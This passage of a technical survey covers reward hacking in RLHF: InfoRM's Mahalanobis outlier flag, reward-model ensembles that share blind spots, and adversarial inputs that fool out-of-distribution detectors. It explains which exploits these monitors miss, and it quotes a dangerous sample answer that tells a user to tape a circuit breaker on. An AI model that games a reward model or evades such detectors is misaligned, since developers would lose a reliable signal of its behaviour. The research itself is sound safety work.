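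They also varied the strength of each remedy, and only reconstruction showed a clear link between strength and the quality of the uncertainty score. They suspect that the distance-based remedies perform poorly because ordinary distance between images doesn't reliably measure how similar their content is. A photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels can be further from the original than a photograph of something else.

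The same problem is worse for text. "Take it with food" and "Never take it with food" differ by one word, so they are close by most measures of text distance. A distance-preserving network would have to give them different features, but the lower bound allows that difference to be tiny and the upper bound keeps it from being large. The upper bound also limits how differently a reward model can score the two sentences.

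Engineers now rely mostly on large pretrained networks, which learn many distinctions before anyone chooses a task. But on ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that these networks gained useful distinctions only very slowly as their size increased.

### Two answers a reward model could confuse

A reward model gets even less guidance from its labels than a classifier with a thousand categories. Each comparison supplies one fact, which of two responses the annotator preferred. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r = w\cdot h$, the Bradley-Terry loss pulls the features of the winning response in the direction

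$$\frac{\partial \log P(y_w \succ y_l)}{\partial h(y_w)} = \big(1-P(y_w \succ y_l)\big)\,w$$

and pushes those of the losing response the opposite way. Both are movements along $w$. The loss does nothing directly to preserve any other direction.

Suppose a user writes that the kettle trips the circuit breaker whenever it is switched on, and asks what to do. Here are two possible answers:

- "Stop using the kettle. Its heating element has probably failed. Replace it, and call an electrician if another appliance trips the breaker too."
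- "Keep using the kettle. Your breaker has probably worn out. Tape its switch in the on position, and call an electrician if the kettle stops heating."

The second answer is dangerous. Suppose that in every comparison used to train the reward model, annotators chose between a specific, practical answer and a vague one. Three features would fit every label: whether the response addresses the user's problem, whether it names a cause, and whether it gives a next step. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, both kettle answers have the features (1, 1, 1) and a reward of 4.5. A vague reply about the many possible causes of electrical trouble has the features (0, 0, 0) and a reward of 0, so the model gives either kettle answer a 98.9% chance of beating it.

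Both answers are the same distance from the reference data under any metric on these features. If good answers in the reference data usually had all three features, the dangerous answer looks ordinary. The prediction error that Yu and colleagues compute from a reward model's internal activity would also be the same for both. The features don't capture the difference between the answers, but the texts are easy to tell apart, and the starting model may well assign a low probability to the advice about tape.

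Real reward models start as language models, which have learned to represent far more about a text than the example's three features because they were trained to predict the next word. Developers often then train them on preferences for only one pass through the data. A current reward model therefore very probably represents the difference between "stop using" and "keep using", and exact collapse is less likely than in a classifier trained from scratch. The more realistic worry is that the model represents the difference in only a few of its several thousand directions, so a distance computed over all of them would miss it.

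### A reward model that keeps less

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tackled that problem by having the reward model keep less information about its input. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each input through an *information bottleneck* into a short list of noisy numbers and computes the reward from those numbers alone.

For each prompt and response, the language model outputs an average $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each of 128 or 256 numbers. It draws each number at random from the normal distribution with that average and spread, and a small network turns the resulting list $s$, the latent representation, into a reward. Training maximises

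$$\log P(y_w \succ y_l) \;-\; \beta \sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\;\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The second penalizes the information kept about each response. A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response is pure noise and adds no penalty. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 2.3 nats, or 0.23 after multiplying by 0.1, the value of $\beta$ that worked best. If both responses in a pair use such a number, the penalty is 0.46. Giving each response a 50% chance of winning produces a Bradley-Terry loss of only 0.69, so the number has to improve the ranking considerably to be worth keeping.

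The detector then takes four steps:

1. Collect responses from the starting model and from the policy, and compute the latent representation of each with InfoRM.
2. Compute the mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the starting model's representations, and measure each policy response by its squared Mahalanobis distance, $D^2=(s-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-m)$.
3. Convert the distance to a p-value. If the starting model's representations are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. The p-value is the chance that an ordinary response would be at least this far out.
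4. Flag every response with a p-value below 0.01 and report the share flagged, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

In 128 dimensions, ordinary responses have an average $D^2$ of 128 and the threshold is about 168. If the policy still wrote like the starting model, the detector would flag about 1% of its responses.

Using fewer dimensions can make exploits easier to detect. Suppose an exploit shifts the representation by six standard deviations in one direction. The squared distance over 4,096 directions separates exploits from ordinary responses with an AUROC of about 0.61. Over 128 directions that include the shifted one, the AUROC is about 0.92.

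### What the InfoRM experiments found

Miao and colleagues trained policies from four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and had GPT-4 label which of the policies' responses were exploits. On prompts from 15 datasets, the exploits lay far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's latent space, while the policies' other responses stayed close to them. When they compared distance measures on one dataset, only Mahalanobis distance separated the exploits. Straight-line distance left heavy overlap between the groups, and cosine distance was close to zero for every response.

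They repeated the analysis in the latent space of a standard reward model, where the responses were more scattered and outliers did not reliably correspond to exploits. They conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM's latent space and use the flag only there. A developer who computes the same distance on an ordinary reward model's features should not expect the same result.

The bottleneck did little harm to the reward model's accuracy. With Llama2, the model with the bottleneck ranked 73.7% of held-out helpfulness pairs correctly, against 73.6% for the standard model. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons from other sources, it scored 68.7% against 64.9%. With Qwen2.5, the gain on RewardBench was only 1.2 points. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote shorter responses, as expected if the bottleneck removes some of the reward model's preference for length.

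The share of flagged responses, which rises late in training runs that go wrong, also helped decide when to stop training. With Llama2 and a standard reward model, stopping on that signal produced a better policy, by GPT-4's judgement, than adding a KL penalty. This is stronger evidence than the plots because acting on the signal improved the policy. But a stopping rule needs only a signal that moves at roughly the right time, so this result doesn't show that the detector can correctly flag a single response.

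### Gaps in the evidence

The labels are the biggest weakness. The instructions to GPT-4 define an exploit as a response that repeats itself severely, refuses a harmless question out of excessive caution, or strays far from the question. These are all known patterns that are visible in the text. The dangerous kettle answer fits none of them, so GPT-4 would probably label it normal. The responses labeled normal stay close to the starting model's, but any number of them could be subtle exploits.

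Miao and colleagues show the separation in plots and do not report an AUROC or a rate of missed exploits with the main results. Before testing the representations, they applied a mapping that preserves local structure and, by their account, makes exploits easier to distinguish as outliers. They also kept only representations within a high-probability ellipsoid, so that the data look closer to a normal distribution.

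The second step matters because the chi-squared test is sensitive to small errors in the estimated spread. If ordinary responses varied 10% more in every direction than the filtered sample does, the test would flag about 24% of them in 128 dimensions, instead of 1%. A policy that wrote equally good answers with slightly more variety would raise the flag rate in the same way. Developers can check the estimated spread by running the test on fresh responses from the starting model and confirming that it flags about 1%.

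Miao and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the distance $D$ from the reward during training. Very few of the resulting policies' responses were flagged, but that isn't independent evidence that exploits disappeared, because training had penalised the quantity the flag is based on. GPT-4's comparisons of the policies are a better test, and their results are more mixed. With Qwen2.5 on prompts about harmful requests, the policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty beat one trained on a standard reward model in 77.1% of comparisons and lost in 4.3%. Against a policy trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%. Without the distance penalty, the InfoRM policy lost to the KL-penalty policy more often than it won.

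### What distance says about reward error

There is also a theoretical argument that this distance tracks error in the reward as well as novelty. Assume that true quality is a weighted sum of the features, $\theta^*\cdot h$, and that the training comparisons determine the weights only up to some uncertainty. The possible weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate $\hat\theta$, narrow in directions where the training data varied a lot and wide where they varied little. The lowest reward that any weights in the ellipsoid give to a response is

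$$\hat\theta\cdot h \;-\; \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

where $B$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. When the features average zero, the second square root is the Mahalanobis distance. Subtracting it from the reward amounts to training on the most pessimistic estimate that the data allow.

Miao and colleagues make further approximations to reach this result, including treating the two responses in a comparison as independent draws from the starting model. But both responses answer the same prompt, so they share many features, which cancel when the reward model compares them. The comparisons may therefore be much less informative in some directions than $\Sigma$ implies, and the distance would understate the uncertainty there.

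The first assumption matters more. If true quality is a function of the features, two responses with the same features are equally good. The kettle answers break that assumption. They have the same features and the same pessimistic reward, but one is dangerous and the formula doesn't flag it. The derivation covers errors in the weights but not errors from missing features.

### Keeping less and missing more

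The work on feature collapse recommends that a network keep more information, while InfoRM works by keeping less. The two are consistent if we separate the two errors that Li and colleagues measured. A bottleneck reduces the error from irrelevant directions, because a distance over 128 useful numbers contains less noise than one over thousands. But it can only increase the error from missing differences. Training penalizes the information that the bottleneck retains, so anything that doesn't help rank the training comparisons is turned into noise. A standard reward model might have kept the distinction between "stop using" and "keep using" from its pretraining as a language model, but a strong enough bottleneck would erase it unless some annotator's choice had depended on it.

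The exploits in the experiments still showed up, partly because the reward in InfoRM depends only on the latent representation. An exploit can earn a higher reward than ordinary responses only if its representation differs from theirs. If the reward were a weighted sum of the latent numbers, a response's Mahalanobis distance would be at least the number of standard deviations between its reward and the starting model's average reward. An exploit with an extreme reward therefore couldn't have a small distance.

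This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In 128 dimensions, a response whose reward is five standard deviations above average, but which is otherwise typical, has an average squared distance of 152. That is below the threshold of 168, and the test would flag such a response only about 16% of the time. A simple alarm for unusually high rewards would catch it every time. The distance helps only when a response is unusual in ways that the reward alone doesn't reveal, as repetitive or evasive answers may well be.

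An exploit that looks like a good ordinary answer in the latent space triggers neither alarm. To find it, a developer needs information from outside those features, such as the starting model's probabilities, the output of a separately trained network or a person's review of a random sample. Adding comparisons between safe and dangerous advice to the preference data would also push the bottleneck to preserve the difference, but only for kinds of danger the developer has already thought of.

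## Ensembles that agree on the same mistake

When a reward model's features don't distinguish a safe answer from a dangerous one, any detector that reads those features can't distinguish them either. Developers therefore often train several reward models for the same task, called an *ensemble*, and compare their scores. If one model has a blind spot that the others lack, an answer that exploits it should make the scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, describes ensembles as the predominant approach.

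### Too little data and noisy labels

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in a reward model. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels. If two summaries are equally good, annotators will split between them no matter how many people a developer asks. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. If the training comparisons contain no Welsh, the model's preference between two Welsh answers is partly a guess, and Welsh comparisons would improve it. The ambiguity and disagreement terms in the earlier entropy formula estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively.

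Disagreement between the models in an ensemble should rise outside the validated region because many settings of a network's weights fit a finite set of comparisons equally well. These settings must give similar scores where comparisons are dense. Elsewhere the data doesn't constrain them, so models that started from different random weights or trained on different samples of the data can give different scores.

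Averaging reward models worked in one small artificial world. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for an agent that should stay in the inner of two rooms. The agent that supplied the data seldom left that room, so the models had little information about the outer room, and single models sometimes gave it spuriously high rewards. Some new policies trained on a single model earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five models, every new policy did at least as well as the agent that had supplied the data.

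Averaging five independent errors of equal size cuts the typical error to 45% of its original size. But the networks studied were small and did not start from a shared pretrained model, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the benefit of ensembling may not carry over to larger systems.

### Subtracting the disagreement

A developer can go beyond averaging and lower the reward of any response on which the models disagree. With scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ from $K$ models, a common rule is

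$$R = \bar r - \lambda s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean score, $s$ is the standard deviation and $\lambda$ is the weight on disagreement. The scores below are invented, for three replies to one question, with $\lambda = 1$. They are based on two real outputs in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). One was an off-topic reply that got a positive score from one model but not from the whole ensemble, and the other was a wordy non-answer that every model rated highly.

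| Reply | Five scores | Mean | $s$ | Mean − $s$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Off-topic | 0.5, 1.0, 4.0, 6.5, 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Wordy non-answer | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.16 | 4.84 | 1 |

Ranking by the mean alone would put the off-topic reply above the correct one, and the spread penalty reverses that. The penalty doesn't help with the wordy non-answer, which has the same spread as the correct reply, so no value of $\lambda$ can put the correct reply first. Ranking by the lowest of the five scores also fails, because the non-answer's lowest score is 4.8 and the correct reply's is 2.8.

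The scores also need a common zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula ignores any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so two models with identical preferences could differ by ten points on every response and appear to disagree strongly. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual ensemble rules from one expression. They imagine an adversary who may shift the distribution of possible rewards downwards but pays a KL cost for doing so. If the weight on that cost equals the weight $\tau$ on the policy's own KL penalty, the worst-case reward is

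$$-\tau\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-r_k/\tau}\Big)$$

For large $\tau$ this expression approaches the mean, and as $\tau$ shrinks to zero it approaches the lowest score. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. With $\tau = 1$, the exact expression gives the off-topic reply 1.6. The variance formula gives it −1.4, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. The wordy reply's score drops only from 5 to 4.99.

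Small ensembles also estimate spread poorly. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from five models at about 71%. If the scores are normally distributed, five models will underestimate the spread by more than half for about one response in eleven, and three models will do so for more than one in five. A policy optimised against $\bar r - \lambda s$ will tend to find these responses, because their penalty is less than half what it should be.

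### A weak link between disagreement and error

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement between ensemble members tracks error in reward models fine-tuned from a language model. They used human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. For each member, they copied the same pretrained language model, gave it a new random final layer and trained the whole network on a separately drawn random half of the comparisons, counting each one twice.

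They first used the ensemble for *active learning*, in which the model chooses the examples that people label. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one that looked most informative, until they had 4,096 labels. Picking the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most was not significantly better than picking at random. Neither was picking the one where a single model was least sure, or the one containing the summary that a randomly chosen member scored highest.

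That failure had several possible causes, such as the comparisons all being about equally informative. So they trained one reward model on the full dataset, used its probabilities to generate artificial labels, and trained ensembles on a subset of those labels. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could measure each ensemble's error directly. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

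Suppose the two quantities are jointly normal with that best correlation. If a developer sends the most disputed tenth of comparisons to human reviewers, they will see about a quarter of the worst tenth of errors, compared with a tenth if the comparisons were chosen at random.

The test may also overstate how well disagreement detects errors, because it counts only departures from the label-generating model as errors. If that model favoured long summaries and the ensemble learned the same preference, the test would score the ensemble as correct.

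Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works with little data because each copy stays close to what the pretrained model already represents, which also limits how much the copies can differ. Gleave and Irving also note that they studied only one task and that the correlation was still growing slowly with ensemble size, so thousands of members might do better.

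### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about shared pretraining by pretraining their own language models. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using different random seeds that also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five further seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article.

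The 25 models were nearly interchangeable on familiar data. The table shows their accuracy on held-out Reddit comparisons, with the standard deviation across models, and how often two models picked the same summary out of 16, which would happen 6% of the time by chance.

| Size | Accuracy | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.5% | 44.7% |
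| 770M | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| 3B | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Two models from different pretraining seeds chose different summaries more than half the time, and they also disagreed this often on the assistant task. No one could have predicted this from accuracy on held-out comparisons.

The chosen summaries were also partly overfitted to the model that chose them. With the 3-billion-parameter models and best-of-64, the average score of the chosen summary rose from 0.67 to 2.88 according to the model that chose it. Models with the same pretraining gave it 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when models with different pretraining did the scoring. Only a ninth disappeared when the pretraining was the same, so those models repeated many of the choosing model's errors.

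Pairs of reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured the rank correlation between the two models' scores. The correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak and when the two models came from different pretraining seeds. This supports the idea that disagreement grows as a policy moves away from the training data.

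Averaging the scores of five reward models improved the results. With the largest models and best-of-64 on Reddit posts, the chosen summary scored higher than the starting policy's under a much larger reward model in 85.3% of cases for a single model, 87.3% for five that shared pretraining and 90.0% for five that did not. For the separately pretrained models, subtracting the standard deviation from the average gave 89.5%, and taking the lowest score gave 88.3%. These conservative rules did slightly better than averaging only with the smaller models. Most of the benefit came from cancelling individual errors, and penalising disagreement added little.

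*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports more hopeful results. It found no overoptimisation under best-of-N when the policy was judged by the ensemble's lowest score or by the mean score minus a multiple of the variance. Under reinforcement learning, adding a small KL penalty to either method prevented overoptimisation completely. However, that study used synthetic labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, and in their reinforcement-learning runs the larger model's score still fell for some ensembles.

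A judge trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble can share the ensemble's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen the preference data, as the judge instead of the larger reward model.

### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policy had picked up in training, and found five that the ensembles did not prevent:

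- On the assistant task, answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% under the ensemble.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied more. The longest sequence of characters they shared with the post doubled.
- News summaries trained for faithfulness became much shorter.
- They also dropped most specific numbers, which removes one way of being wrong.

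Policies trained on individual ensemble members picked up the same habits, so averaging the members could not cancel them. Length shifted in opposite directions on the two summarising tasks, but the members agreed on the direction in each task.

Preferred Reddit summaries in the preference data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but every model in an ensemble could learn to reward length from that small difference. Suppose five models add 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each 100 extra words. Their standard deviation grows by 0.07 points per 100 words, as the theory of epistemic uncertainty predicts, but their mean grows by 1.0. Subtracting the standard deviation therefore lowers the incentive to write more by only 7%, and its weight $\lambda$ would have to exceed 14 to remove the incentive. A variance penalty with a weight of 1 would stop the reward from rising with length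 only at 10,000 extra words.

Eisenstein and colleagues similarly argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate shared from individual error algebraically. In their simplest case, the score from model $j$ is the true quality plus a shared error $c$ plus an error $u_j$ of its own, all independent. With $J$ models, the error of the average score and the expected disagreement (the mean squared distance from the average) are

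$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement between the models does not reflect their shared error $c$. If five models have individual errors with variance 4 and no shared error, their disagreement is 3.2 and the error of their average score has variance 0.8. If their individual errors instead have variance 0.25 and their shared error has variance 1, disagreement falls to 0.2, but the variance of the average score's error rises to 1.05. A developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would therefore choose the less accurate one.

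No statistic computed from the scores can solve this. If we add any amount to a response's true quality and subtract it from every model's error, the scores don't change. Five scores near 5.0 fit an excellent reply just as well as a poor one that all five models overrate by four points. Afrin and Shihab use this to prove that we cannot identify a shared, response-dependent error from the models' scores without outside evidence or further assumptions.

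The benefit of adding models shrinks quickly. If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, then $J$ models are equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent models. In one test, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

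Afrin and Shihab also had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Plain averaging chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a rule that penalised disagreement, a difference well within the noise. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging all five models beat single models by 2.8 percentage points. The model that generated the answers solved only 3% of problems, so these results provide little evidence about stronger policies, but they are consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that no rule for combining scores clearly beats the mean.

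### Cheaper ensembles and other estimates

Training several large reward models is expensive, so researchers often share one pretrained network among many small output layers, or *heads*. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three linear heads prevented overoptimisation about as well as three full reward models. This may mean that the heads work well, or that three full models built from the same pretrained network were hardly more diverse than the heads. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model disagreed on the same prompts and responses, which the paper takes as evidence of meaningful differences in learned preferences. But the heads all inherit any feature collapse in the frozen network.

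A *Bayesian last layer* needs only one reward model. It treats the final layer's weights as uncertain and calculates how much the reward varies across the weights consistent with the data. Hahami and colleagues favour it because it gives a mean and a variance in a single pass. That variance is closely related to the distance penalty of Miao and colleagues, so it also misses errors caused by missing features.

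*RewardUQ* compares ensembles of heads with Bayesian methods by giving each response an interval, its reward plus or minus a multiple of the estimated uncertainty. A predicted preference counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Good methods are often confident when right and seldom confident when wrong. In the table of invented replies, with a multiple of 1, the correct reply has an interval from 2.8 to 3.2. The off-topic reply's interval, from 0.7 to 7.3, overlaps it, so the wrong preference at least counts as unconfident. The wordy non-answer's interval, from 4.8 to 5.2, does not overlap it, so preferring that reply is a confident error, the kind this measure penalises most.

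The model's size and starting point mattered more in those experiments than the method of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. This should make the scores more accurate, but if all the members start from the same tuned model, they also inherit its errors, and Gleave and Irving's conjecture implies that they will disagree less about those errors.

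### When disagreement rises and distance falls

A novelty score and ensemble disagreement can also contradict each other. *Pessimism's Paradox* compares three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, each trained on preference pairs while held to its starting model with a different strength, then optimised against the average of three small reward models. From the loosest version to the tightest, disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, while the distance of the responses from the reward model's training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163. The tightest policy would therefore have been the least suspect under a guard based on distance and the most suspect under one based on disagreement.

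This is weak evidence. With three versions, a random ordering would produce a perfect trend in a given direction one time in six. The proposed mechanism is that tight training makes a policy's output less varied and pushes it outside the reward model's training data, but the measured distances moved the other way. Next-word entropy, the measure of variety, was 0.81 to 0.82 for all three versions, and it rose slightly in the tightest version during later training. The paper formally claims that entropy falls as the constraint tightens, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite. The measure of reward hacking was also mostly negative, meaning the normalised proxy reward was usually below the normalised true reward.

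The conflict between the two scores is still plausible because the distance depends on the direction of a response's internal vector in one reward model, while disagreement depends on how three separately trained models turn their vectors into rewards. Those models can give different rewards to a response that lies close to the average of the training data.

### Which errors disagreement can reveal

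Whether disagreement exposes an error depends on how the error arose, and on what the members of the ensemble have in common.

| Source of the error | Do the members disagree? |
|---|---|
| Chance in fine-tuning, such as the sample of comparisons | Yes, if each member has its own sample or seed |
| Chance in pretraining | Only if the members were pretrained separately |
| A habit of the annotators, such as preferring longer answers | No, because every member learns it |
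| A difference that no comparison tested, such as "stop using" against "keep using" the faulty kettle | Only if the members happen to treat it differently |
| A fact that none of the members has learned | Not reliably, since they may all share a popular mistake |

Errors that disagreement cannot reveal matter more under optimisation. A policy trained on the mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation gets less reward from exploits that only one or two members overrate, but keeps nearly all the reward from exploits that every member overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that, if extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, best-of-N overrates its chosen response by at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the average score's error. Adding models cannot reduce $v$ below the variance of the shared error. If the shared error has a standard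 deviation of 1 and N = 1,000, the bound never falls below about 3.7 points, however many models the developer adds.

Finding an error that all the models share takes evidence from outside the ensemble, and another learned judge may not be good enough, because a noisy judge's errors look exactly like a shared error. Two judges with unrelated errors would solve this problem. But the two held-out judges that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of only 0.42 on maths problems, which have exact answers to check against, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which only human judgement can settle.

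## Inputs found by search against a detector

Researchers measure a detector's error rate on a test set that nobody chose with that detector in mind. A training run does choose. It makes some responses more common and others rarer, and the detector's few mistakes may be among the responses it favours. What an average error rate tells a developer therefore depends on how the inputs arise:

- *Incidental* inputs are merely unfamiliar, like a photograph of an animal the classifier never saw. They have no connection to the detector, so its average miss rate is a fair forecast.
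- *Searched* inputs come from someone who tries many candidates and keeps the one that the detector rates as most familiar. The miss rate on these can be close to 100% even if the average is 1%.
- *Reward-selected* outputs come from an optimiser that favours whatever the reward model scores highly and makes no use of the detector. Their miss rate depends on whether the highest-scoring responses are also the ones the detector tends to miss.

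Most published evidence on the worst case concerns searched images.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks, whose units leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such networks become almost certain of their answers as an input moves far from the data in nearly any direction.

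The proof treats an image as a list of numbers $x$ and multiplies all of them by a growing factor $\alpha$. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Beyond some value of $\alpha$, the input stays in a single region, where the score of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

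The top class's lead over the others then grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two classes and a lead that grows by 0.1 per unit of $\alpha$, confidence is about 99.3% at $\alpha = 50$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 100$. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only means that a larger $\alpha$ is needed to reach the same confidence.

Hein and colleagues tested the result by scaling up images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the median scaling factor was 8.1. Scaling can push images outside the valid brightness range, but after the researchers forced them back into it, 99.9% of them still received a confidence above 95%. Changing the architecture can remove the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and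 proves that it comes to dominate the original classes far from the data.

The theorem does not apply directly to reward models, because text can't be multiplied by a constant and language models rescale their activations at every layer. But if a reward model scores responses by length, the probability it assigns to preferring one response similarly keeps rising as that response gets longer.

### Small changes that reverse a detector

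Hein and colleagues also used the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence to tell smoothed noise from photographs, with an AUROC of 0.827. They then had an algorithm adjust each noise image to raise the classifier's confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3 of the brightness range. The adjusted images still looked like noise, but the AUROC fell to 0.035.

Training the classifier to have low confidence on noise raised the AUROC on ordinary noise to 1.000 but left it at 0.032 on noise found by search. Training on searched noise, a method called ACET, raised the AUROC on searched noise to 0.999. It did not help the classifier recognise CIFAR-100 photographs as unfamiliar (AUROC 0.852, against 0.856 without ACET).

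Much smaller changes are enough to fool a detector. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) showed this for the leading detectors of the time in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, and proposed training on altered images as a remedy. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) found in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that researchers had tested such remedies with attacks that were too weak. Some had altered images to fool the classifier rather than the detector, and others had allowed changes of only 1/255 of the brightness range. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues aimed changes of up to 8/255, about 3%, at the detector, almost every defence did worse than guessing.

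In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) repeated the test with changes of the same size. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. ATOM trains on altered unfamiliar images and HALO on altered versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images, while plain outlier exposure uses unaltered images.

| Unfamiliar data | Images altered | Outlier exposure | ATOM | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
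| CIFAR-100 | None | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unfamiliar only | 0.002 | 0.498 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar only | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.669 |
| House numbers | None | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.946 |
| House numbers | Unfamiliar only | 0.000 | 0.513 | 0.823 |
| House numbers | Familiar only | 0.042 | 0.257 | 0.809 |

The detector that did best on unaltered images of house numbers was useless once an algorithm had altered them. ATOM's training protected it somewhat when the out-of-distribution images were altered, but very little when the in-distribution images were. HALO remained effective in both cases but lost seven points on unaltered CIFAR-100 images.

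Leading detectors were still highly susceptible to such attacks in 2026, according to *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026). The paper's method scores many noisy copies of an input, takes the median, and adds a bonus if the scores hardly vary. Under attack it beat earlier methods by up to 40 AUROC points, but the noise level that protects best against attacks differs from the one that works best on unaltered images. *RODEO* (2025), another robustly trained detector, falls from an average AUROC of 0.874 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 0.693 under the strongest attack its developers tried.

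These figures are only as reliable as the attacks used to obtain them. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) designed better attacks in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* and found that ATOM and ACET were both much less robust than they had appeared in an earlier evaluation.

### What a certificate guarantees

A *certified* detector comes with a proof that no change to the input up to a given size can push its score past a stated limit. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) obtains such proofs by interval bound propagation, which starts with a range of values for each pixel and calculates the range of every later unit. If a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0.49 and 0.51 and $x_2$ between 0.19 and 0.21, its output lies between 0.35 and 0.45. The ranges widen with every layer, so the method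 gives useful limits only for fairly shallow networks, which classify less accurately.

Meinke and colleagues avoid that cost by certifying only a small separate network that estimates the probability $p$ that an image is familiar. An ordinary classifier of any design handles the $K$ classes, and the system mixes its answer with an even guess according to $p$. Its confidence then cannot exceed

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\max p + \frac{1}{K}$$

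where the maximum covers every permitted alteration of the image. With ten classes and a proven maximum of 0.2, confidence stays at or below 28%, whatever the large classifier computes.

They report a guaranteed AUROC, which is a lower limit on

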